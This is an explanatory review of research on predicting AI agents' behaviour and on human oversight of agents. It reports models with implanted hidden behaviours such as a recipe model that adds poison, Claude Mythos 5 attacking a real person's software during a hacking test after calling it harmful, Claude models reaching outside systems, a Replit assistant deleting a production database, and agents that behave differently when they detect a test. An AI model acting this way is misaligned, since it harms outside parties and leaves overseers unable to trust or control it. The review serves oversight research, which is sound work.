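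An advantage can also be real but too small to be useful. Suppose a model predicts its own answers correctly 55% of the time and other models predict them correctly 52% of the time. Over 5,000 questions, that difference would be clear evidence of self-knowledge, but the model would still be wrong about itself almost half the time. The p-value that Naphade and colleagues report is evidence that an advantage exists, but it doesn't measure its size.

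*Strangers to Themselves* reports slight signs of the same thing. When the models had seen the exact items, their forecasts correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, self-forecasts still correlated at 0.12 with the remaining variation in the models' own behaviour, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Blandfort and Pawar are reluctant to call this self-knowledge, because a forecast could also draw on features of the items that didn't show up in the other models' behaviour.

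In Blandfort and Pawar's main control, a model asked about "AI agents in general" may imagine what it would do itself and report that. If so, equal scores would show that self-knowledge had influenced both answers. They rewrote the questions in the third person to reduce this risk and again found no difference. This doesn't eliminate the risk, since the model still has to read each test item. The better evidence is that the forecasts fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as the forecaster's own, with a gap of 0.02. If models were mainly describing themselves, the gap would be wider.

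Asking about one specific case is therefore more promising for an overseer than asking about general habits. A coding assistant that is shown the code and asked what it will do about a particular failing test has more information to base its forecast on than one asked how often it rewrites tests.

### Training a model to report on itself

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. All four became better at predicting how they would answer the kind of questions used in training, but the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other tests. The training also changed the models' answers. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour shifted most, so its forecasts partly described how it had behaved before training. A developer who tries this has to measure the model's behaviour again after training and score the forecasts against the new measurements.

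A more specialized approach is to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven implanted behaviours. One version gave safe recipes but added a poisonous ingredient when the user asked for fish. The models did not report such behaviours by default, but with the add-on they reported each of the seven at least some of the time.

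An earlier add-on, which other researchers trained on a collection of models with known behaviours, missed some of the seven entirely. In those cases, more than 95% of the time, it described a behaviour the model didn't have. The new method roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it requires the data the developer used to fine-tune the model. An overseer who buys access to a commercial agent will rarely have that data. So far, the evidence comes from one fairly small model.

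### A model that judged an attack harmful and attacked anyway

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggests that it is not safe to rely on an agent's forecast of its own behaviour, even when the question is direct and concerns a specific, serious case. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

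During the incident, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. They returned the model to a point just before the attack and edited its summary of the work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information that the target was a real person outside the test. From each edited summary, they let the model continue, with simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed, and separately asked it about the target and the limits of the task.

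After about four factual edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

The researchers asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would cause harm and whether it was allowed, so its answers were not forecasts of its own behaviour. The researchers do not report asking whether it would attack, a question it might have answered correctly. An overseer who heard the model call an attack harmful would be mistaken to treat this as a forecast that it would hold back.

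Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked when they had said that an attack would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the wording of the question, because the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in only three of them (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) when the question was just whether the target was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it also wrote more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, so its restraint may not carry over to real work. The edited summaries also sometimes contradicted themselves, which gave models some reason to discount the new information.

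The question itself may explain part of the gap. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A model working on a long task may never consider harm unless an overseer asks about it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than in answers to direct questions, though they couldn't check this without details of the training. They also found that the longer Mythos 5 worked, the more likely it was to describe the target as simulated, though it had no evidence for this. An answer given at the start of a run may therefore be out of date by the middle.

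In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs. The rates for the seven other models ranged from 0% to 32% and averaged about 7%, so a forecast for Mythos 5 based on that average would have been far too low. The average behaviour of other models was the best predictor in *Strangers to Themselves*, but that study mostly measured whether a forecast ranks situations correctly. A model can follow the usual ranking and still misbehave far more often than other models.

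To test a self-forecast in a case like this, a tester should return the agent to a point partway through the task and ask three questions: whether the action is allowed, whether it would cause harm, and what the agent will do next. Each question should go to a separate copy of the agent, and another copy should continue the task in a sealed environment without being asked anything, because a question about harm could change what the agent does. The tester can then compare the forecast with what the unquestioned copy does, and check whether the answers about permission and harm predict its actions.

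## Whether overseers who can predict a system also catch its errors

An overseer can predict an agent's next action correctly and still miss that the action is a mistake. For example, a coding assistant might write that it will refresh expired tokens in auth.py, and an engineer might approve the edit because it matches what they expected. If the new code also refreshes tokens for closed accounts, the engineer has predicted the edit correctly but approved a bug.

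Being able to predict a system could make an overseer better or worse at catching its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave a reason for each possibility before running their experiments. Someone who understands a model may be better equipped to correct it, but may also follow it more readily because they can see how it reached its answer. The researchers declined to guess which effect would be stronger.

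### Predicting a model and correcting its mistakes

In the study, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which adds up a fixed amount for each feature of an apartment. Some saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half could see the amounts, or weights, and half saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices.

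In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price|

A low simulation error means the person can predict the model. Deviation should be low when the model is accurate and high when it is badly wrong. The researchers ended with a case the model would get badly wrong, an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced the apartment.

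People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted it best. On ordinary apartments, though, they followed their model's prices no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights followed theirs. On average, people would have done better to adopt the model's price than to adjust it. The model priced the three-bathroom apartment too high, and people who could see the weights corrected that error less than people who couldn't, even though seeing a simple model's weights helped people predict it.

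Three more experiments tested how robust this was.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people correct less when they saw the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction, and a warning about odd apartments for half the participants | Yes without the warning, no with it |

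Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with numbers, so they didn't notice the strange layout. Their forecasts may also have misled them. People who saw the weights correctly forecast that the model would give an inflated price, and that number was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights tended to assume that the model would allow for the layout, so they forecast a lower price. That forecast was wrong, but it gave them a more sensible starting point for their own estimate.

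This second explanation is incomplete, because nobody in the fourth experiment forecast the model's price, and seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting it. A message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed this effect for one of two odd apartments. For the other, a smaller difference remained that could be due to chance.

The experiments were large, but they covered one simple model and one kind of mistake, and participants had little time to study the weights. The researchers used the weights to work out which apartments would fool the model, which would have been harder with a model they couldn't inspect. An explanation may therefore help an auditor look for failures in advance, even if it distracts someone who has to judge one case after another.

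### Predicting an AI and making the decision

Many studies ask people to predict what an AI will do because this is easier than having them do real work with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this proxy task gives the same results as making real decisions with the AI.

Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI answered whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right for 75% of the plates. Its explanations either showed four plates that it considered similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people answered the question themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw only the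 recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

| Result | Similar plates (%) | List of ingredients (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64 | 64 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78 | 81 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63 | 48 |
| People who preferred this explanation when predicting | 62 | 38 |
| People who preferred this explanation when deciding | 37 | 63 |

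A tester who had run only the prediction task would have rated the two explanations, similar plates and a list of ingredients, as equal. In the real task, people overruled the AI's mistakes much more often when they saw similar plates (p = 0.01), although most of them preferred the list of ingredients. Repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

The researchers suggest that people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can make a decision without studying it. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar plates, so people in the real task may have accepted the recommendation without working through the lists. A small follow-up was consistent with this: when 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the proxy task had. Asking engineers to talk through a review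 may therefore make them more attentive than they would normally be.

The study provides little evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors at all, because on the AI's mistakes it compares the two kinds of explanation with each other but not with a recommendation alone. Overall, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendation. But they could have scored 75% by always agreeing with the AI. The study shows that prediction scores can miss a difference in error detection, but it tested too few kinds of explanation, only two, to show how often this happens.

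Later work has looked for conditions in which people reject more of an AI's mistakes. In 2021, Buçinca and two colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the software made them think first, for instance by having them answer before they saw the AI's advice. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this. In maze experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made an answer much easier to check. Explanations from language models often don't do this. A person can check a route through a maze by looking at it, but needs another source to check a false statement in a fluent paragraph. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when its answers were wrong.

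*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, separates skepticism, verification and reliance. The distinction is useful for testing overseers because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still accept a mistake.

### Finding mistakes in an agent's work

In the three experiments described below, researchers also measured how well people catch a language-model agent's errors when they have the agent's account of its work. The participants did not forecast what the agent would do, so the experiments can't show whether good predictors catch more errors.

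*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. The agent produces a trace, a record of its plan, its actions and its reasons for them, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

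In the first study, people ran the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, the agent added only two items to a shopping cart but its log listed three, and the participant believed the log.

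The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished run. People caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a short text that linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the list may have done best because it is a better format or because its tasks were easier.

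For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked such a list to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the new display for four answers and the original one for the other four. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

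| Measure | Original display | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments (%) | 72.9 | 77.1 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds per answer, all answers | 233 | 221 | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Seconds per answer, errors that people caught | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, errors that people missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

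People made two more correct judgments out of 48 with the new display. The published averages imply that this gain came from accepting two more correct answers, since people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They found the errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the interval for that difference includes zero, so it could be chance.

The rise in confidence is more worrying, although its interval only just excludes zero and the estimate is based on 11 missed errors per display. One likely cause is that the new display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent said it had met. The researchers prepared these marks by hand and deliberately followed the agent's trace, so false statements in the trace also got check marks, which could make the agent's account easier to read but not more reliable.

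Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. That may have reduced the difference between the displays, and several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday use.

### Silent and visible defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to the coding assistant's. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a visible defect, which made the supplied checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

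In one task, for example, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but the checks still passed.

Participants readily identified the visible defects, which is unsurprising because they couldn't move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%) and recognized four more but didn't manage to fix them. The rate of fixes ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure depends mostly on these particular defects. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

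Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether a silent defect remained. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where one did. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. After learning how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28%, but their confidence hardly changed.

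Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but not the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect. Finding a defect might itself make someone feel thorough, so this doesn't prove that the rating would work as an early warning. Each rating would also have to be compared with the same person's other ratings, since people who always gave high ratings weren't necessarily more careful than people who gave low ones.

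A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.046), so another study could easily find a smaller one. Four of the six tasks in this experiment contained a defect. If the effect is real, engineers who see long runs of good work may check less carefully than these participants did.

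### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

An overseer may also have to notice that someone else is misleading the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 manipulative designs, such as a data-sharing consent box that is checked by default. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, doing eight others. They could stop a recording or let it continue, which counted as approval.

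The paper reports that oversight helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but its results table shows a higher avoidance rate for ten, the same rate for four and a lower rate for two. Each rate comes from about 11 people, so one person changes it by roughly nine percentage points.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the overseers. In an earlier test without people, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11, people watching Operator avoided the manipulation 91% to 100% of the time. The table shows the five designs Operator had asked about.

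| What the page did | Avoided alone (%) | Avoided when overseeing (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected a harmful setting in advance | 33 | 80 |
| Asked a confusingly worded question | 46 | 82 |
| Demanded personal information | 25 | 50 |
| Hid important information | 20 | 33 |
| Required the user to create an account | 40 | 25 |

Overseers did worst on the kinds of pages where Operator tends to leave the decision to them. This suggests that much of the overall improvement came from Operator's own behavior.

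People also avoided manipulation without recognizing it. They often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. When asked, they said they hadn't noticed a manipulative design in 66% of cases when overseeing and 59% when working alone. Stopping an agent when it does something unexpected is a use of prediction, but it only protects people from manipulation that makes the agent behave oddly. It doesn't protect them when the agent accepts a bad default, because that looks like normal behavior.

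The experiment tested only oversight in which a person watches the agent work, so its results may not hold for an overseer who approves a plan in advance or reviews the finished work. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, compares different forms of oversight.

### Why people miss errors

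Overload has the best experimental support, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned the warning about odd apartments, and it drew people's attention back to what they had missed. In the agent studies, the evidence for overload comes mostly from what participants said. Nine of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study complained that the trace was long or repetitive. Of the 22 people who watched Operator, eight described switching between its written plan and its actions, often missing something, and 13 said they had to guess why it made its choices. Some looked only at the product Operator had picked and never saw the alternatives.

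Overload is only part of the problem. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, even though it was much shorter than the full trace. A summary can leave out the step where the mistake happened. The warning in the apartment experiment kept all the numbers and pointed people to the fact that deserved attention. To give a similar warning about an agent, software would have to identify that fact.

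People may also accept a wrong result because the process behind it looks sensible. In the second Magentic-UI study, six of the 12 participants gave this as a reason for approving a wrong answer. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A clear, conventional plan makes an agent easier to predict and also makes its work look sound. But such a plan may be weak evidence that the result is correct. In the aquarium runs, a person could follow every step of the plan and overlook that the agent had invented a price.

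In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. A developer who does this may read the plan carefully but barely look at the agent's edit.

The evidence here is weaker than for overload because it consists of people's explanations of their own judgments. Participants also used the agent's process to find real errors and to justify accepting correct answers. None of these studies randomly assigned people to see the same wrong answer with or without a sensible-looking plan, which would settle whether the plan makes them more likely to accept it.

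Other errors survive because people's checks couldn't have revealed them. Dissanayake and colleagues have direct evidence of this because they recorded what the programmers did. The table shows how far checking went for the 43 silent defects that remained.

| How far checking got | Defects |
| --- | --- |
| Only the supplied checks | 6 |
| General checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
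| A test of some other possible problem | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the programmer misread | 5 |
| The programmer recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, which cover about four-fifths of the defects, most of the programmers did some checking, but none produced evidence that could have exposed the problem. In the billing task, they could run the supplied example repeatedly, or ask the agent whether its code was correct, and learn nothing about refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

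Interviews suggest that this habit isn't limited to laboratory tasks. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents and found that they took shortcuts, such as treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. Interviews also can't show how many errors developers miss by taking this shortcut.

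The same thing could happen with the coding assistant. If it adds the token refresh, the login test will pass after an hour of uptime, as the engineer predicted. But the test doesn't cover closed accounts. To catch that bug, the engineer has to think of a situation that neither the assistant's note nor the test includes, and correctly predicting the edit doesn't reveal one.

### Measuring prediction and error detection together

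A tester can measure both abilities on the same runs. Engineers read the assistant's note, forecast its next action, see what it did, and then judge whether the action was correct. Some of the actions must be wrong, and the tester has to know which. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) has a simple design for this, with one planted error in each of three AI-written plans and none in two others. The clean cases are necessary because someone who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The tester should report two rates:

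detection rate = wrong actions that the overseer flags / all wrong actions

false alarm rate = correct actions that the overseer flags / all correct actions

The tester can then compare how often engineers catch errors when their forecasts were right with how often they catch them when their forecasts were wrong. If engineers mostly catch the errors they failed to predict, they are noticing surprises and will probably miss mistakes that follow from a plan they found convincing.

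Forecasting could itself change what people notice, as it may have done in the apartment experiments, so a second group of engineers should judge the same actions without forecasting them. A third group could write down how they would fix the bug before reading the assistant's note, to test whether the benefit of estimating a price first carries over to code. That is far from certain, since the third apartment experiment also had a much shorter training phase than the others.

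The planted errors should include some that pass every supplied test and some that follow naturally from the assistant's stated plan. A test made up of crashes and failed checks would give a high detection rate and reveal little about the errors that people miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, detection varied so much between defects that it is better to use many different errors a few times each than to repeat a few errors many times.

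Such a test needs more judgments than most of the agent studies collected. With 24 wrong answers and a detection rate of 54%, as in the last Magentic-UI study, the 95% margin of error is about ±20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of finding an increase in the detection rate from 40% to 60%, a tester would need about 95 judgments of wrong actions in each group. This assumes the judgments are independent, so a tester who collects several from each engineer will need more.

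## Deciding whether predictability supports deployment

After testing the coding assistant, a company still has to decide whether to let it work on real code. A good prediction score counts in the assistant's favour for two reasons. An overseer who can't anticipate a harmful action may be unable to stop it in time. And if an agent keeps surprising its overseer, the overseer probably misunderstands how it behaves.

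The first reason depends on when the overseer can act. If the assistant has to ask before it deletes a file, an engineer can refuse a deletion they didn't expect, as long as they recognize that it is harmful. They may not recognize the harm; in a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers left most of the silent defects in place. If the assistant can delete files without asking, someone had to decide beforehand whether to give it that permission, and that decision depends on a forecast. Prediction therefore matters most for irreversible actions that nobody reviews.

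The second reason is stronger as an argument against deploying an unpredictable agent than as an argument for deploying a predictable one. Surprises can have innocent causes, such as randomness or a better solution than the overseer had in mind, but they are still worth investigating. An overseer can predict an agent's actions correctly many times and still misunderstand it. For example, an engineer could correctly predict that the assistant will leave test files alone but be wrong about why.

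### Predictable agents can be harmful, and unpredictable ones safe

Predictable behavior can be safe, as when a coding assistant reruns the failing test after every edit, or harmful, as when a customer-service agent refunds anyone who asks without checking who they are. The customer-service agent's explanations could be honest, and an overseer could forecast every refund, but this helps the company only if it acts on the forecasts, for instance by adding an identity check.

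Some harmful actions are also hard to foresee. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Anyone who relied on those instructions would have predicted that the assistant would leave the database intact.

A strong chess engine is unpredictable but safe for someone who wants it to win. A weaker player can't predict all its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the engine. But almost anyone can predict that it will beat an amateur. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. To predict the win, a person only needs to know that the engine chooses moves that lead towards checkmate and that it plays better than its opponent.

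This comfort doesn't extend easily to other agents. A chess engine can make only legal moves, and only the result matters. Suppose a company tells a very capable coding agent to make the login test pass. The engineers can be confident that the test will pass, but the agent might repair the token refresh or rewrite the test, and their forecast would be correct either way. They also can't be as sure what training has led a language model to pursue as they can with a chess engine. A deployment decision should therefore rely on forecasts of whether the agent will cross a named limit, rather than forecasts of its exact moves or its success.

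An overseer can also forecast an action correctly and be wrong about its consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. An overseer who believed the instructions could have correctly forecast that Claude would try to break into its target, but would have had no reason to stop it.

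### Why average accuracy hides rare harm

Suppose two overseers forecast whether each of an agent's next 1,000 actions will be harmful, and 20 of the actions are. The table compares the two overseers with someone who always forecasts "harmless".

| Overseer | Accuracy (%) | Harmful actions foreseen, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 harmless actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 97 | 2 | 12 |
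| B | 94 | 16 | 56 |
| Always "harmless" | 98 | 0 | 0 |

The person who never predicts harm has the highest accuracy. Overseer A makes half as many mistakes as overseer B, but in 18 of A's 30 mistakes, A fails to predict a harmful action. B predicts 14 more harmful actions than A but raises 44 more false alarms, about three for each extra harmful action predicted. B is therefore the better overseer unless a needless interruption is more than about a third as bad as a harmful action.

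That calculation depends on how common harm is. If only one action in 5,000 is harmful after deployment, and B's abilities stay the same, B will foresee 16 of the 20 harmful actions in the next 100,000 but raise about 5,700 false alarms. Only one alarm in roughly 360 will be real, so engineers may start to dismiss the alarms. A tester who fills a test with tempting situations should redo this calculation with the rate of harm expected in normal use.

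The counts also give every harmful action equal weight. If one of the 20 is the deletion of a production database and the rest are duplicate emails, an overseer who foresees only the deletion may be more useful than one who foresees all the emails but not the deletion. The tester should report results separately by severity, even though this leaves few cases in each group. Even with all 20 cases combined, the 95% confidence interval for B's detection rate of 80% runs from about 58% to 92%.

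### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the assistant completes 300 test runs without a single harmful surprise. If p is the chance of one in any run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest p that the test doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

So the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a company that runs the assistant 1,000 times a week would see about ten harmful surprises a week.

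For n clean runs, the limit is approximately 3/n, so reducing it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. Other industries have far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite a safety equipment standard whose top level requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, and an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A tester relying on clean runs alone would need about 300,000 to demonstrate that an agent meets the top level of the safety equipment standard.

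The four incidents that Anthropic found show how rare serious harm can be. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. If each incident occupied one transcript, that is a rate of one in 47,000, and a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had only a 0.6% chance of including one. The scan also missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

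Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading rate of harm for Claude, because a software scan found no sign of internet access in about 98% of those transcripts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that a count of incidents is not a rate without a record of exposure, such as the hours of work or the number of tool calls during which an incident could have happened.

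The 1% limit also assumes that the test runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times, and the assistant's behaviour depends entirely on the task, the tester has only 30 independent results and the limit rises to 9.5%.

A similar mistake can make a second check look more useful than it is. Suppose one copy of a model reviews another's work, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their failures were independent, both would miss only 1%. But Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, so the real figure could be much closer to 10%.

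Finally, a harmful surprise counts only if the tester notices it. In the last Magentic-UI study, people caught 54% of wrong answers. If reviewers recognize the same share of harmful actions, 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a harmful-surprise rate as high as about 1.8%.

### New situations and agents with a reason to mislead

A test score applies to a particular agent doing a particular kind of work. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability is valid only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same, so a change to the model, its instructions or its tools calls for new tests of whatever the change affects. If a company gives the coding assistant access to the customer database, earlier forecasts about its edits to auth.py don't show how it will handle customer records.

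Harm can also be far more common in one kind of task than in another. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) of what Anthropic describes as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Watching 300 clean runs of ordinary programming would have provided little basis for forecasting that rate.

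More runs can reduce uncertainty about rare accidents, but they may not help if an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose an agent acts on its stated reasons only when it detects signs of a test. If every test case contains those signs, predictors will score 100% whether there are 300 runs or 300,000. The formula for p doesn't apply here because the test runs aren't a sample of the agent's real work.

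Developers and outside reviewers take this possibility seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, made this its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, because such awareness could have weakened the results of alignment tests.

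A tester can make it harder for the agent to recognize a test by replaying real work with simulated tools, and can compare prediction scores with and without obvious signs of a test. The company should keep collecting forecasts on a random sample of work after deployment. It can give one predictor the agent's explanations and another only a record of the agent's past actions. If the first predictor is more accurate than the second in testing but less accurate in real work, the explanations may have become misleading. The company can only make this comparison if it finds out what the agent did.

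### A reliability score that keeps safety separate

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as web research, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They scored four properties: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their predictability score measures something different from simulatability. After finishing a task, the agent states its confidence that it succeeded, c, as a number from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then:

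predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that always states 90% confidence and succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.91. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches the success rate, but it doesn't show which tasks failed. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, which is how often an agent is more confident about a success than about a failure. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

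These scores can help a company decide which finished work to check. They don't help an overseer stop an action, because the agent states its confidence after the work is done. They also concern success at the task, and an agent can succeed while causing harm. For example, an agent that has to free up disk space may delete the backups and correctly report 100% confidence that it succeeded.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

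safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

A language model rates the severity as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The researchers leave this score out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the others could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

Safety should be scored separately, but the safety score is itself an average and can also hide severe violations. An agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with four low-severity ones. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent should check how many severe violations occurred and what they were. The most recent frontier models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare, but the test used only 26 tasks.

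Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its users don't share. Their study doesn't try to measure this mismatch. Testing simulatability might reveal something about an agent's goals, but only if the explanations and test cases give the predictor a chance to detect them.

### What a real risk judgment rested on

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. None of the report's eight main claims is about how well anyone can predict the models' actions from their explanations. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on. Much of the argument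 depends on this claim, because a lack of evidence for serious misalignment is less reassuring if the models could be hiding it.

Forecasting does play a part in another claim, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but a new model can differ sharply from earlier ones, as Mythos 5 did in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios.

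Anthropic also argues that a model inclined to cause harm would probably try more than once, which would give monitoring several chances to catch it. If monitoring has only a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching at least one of 30. An overseer can therefore discover a problem without predicting any single action. But this helps only if the company can reverse the harm from the attempts it misses. The report covers irreversible threats separately, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

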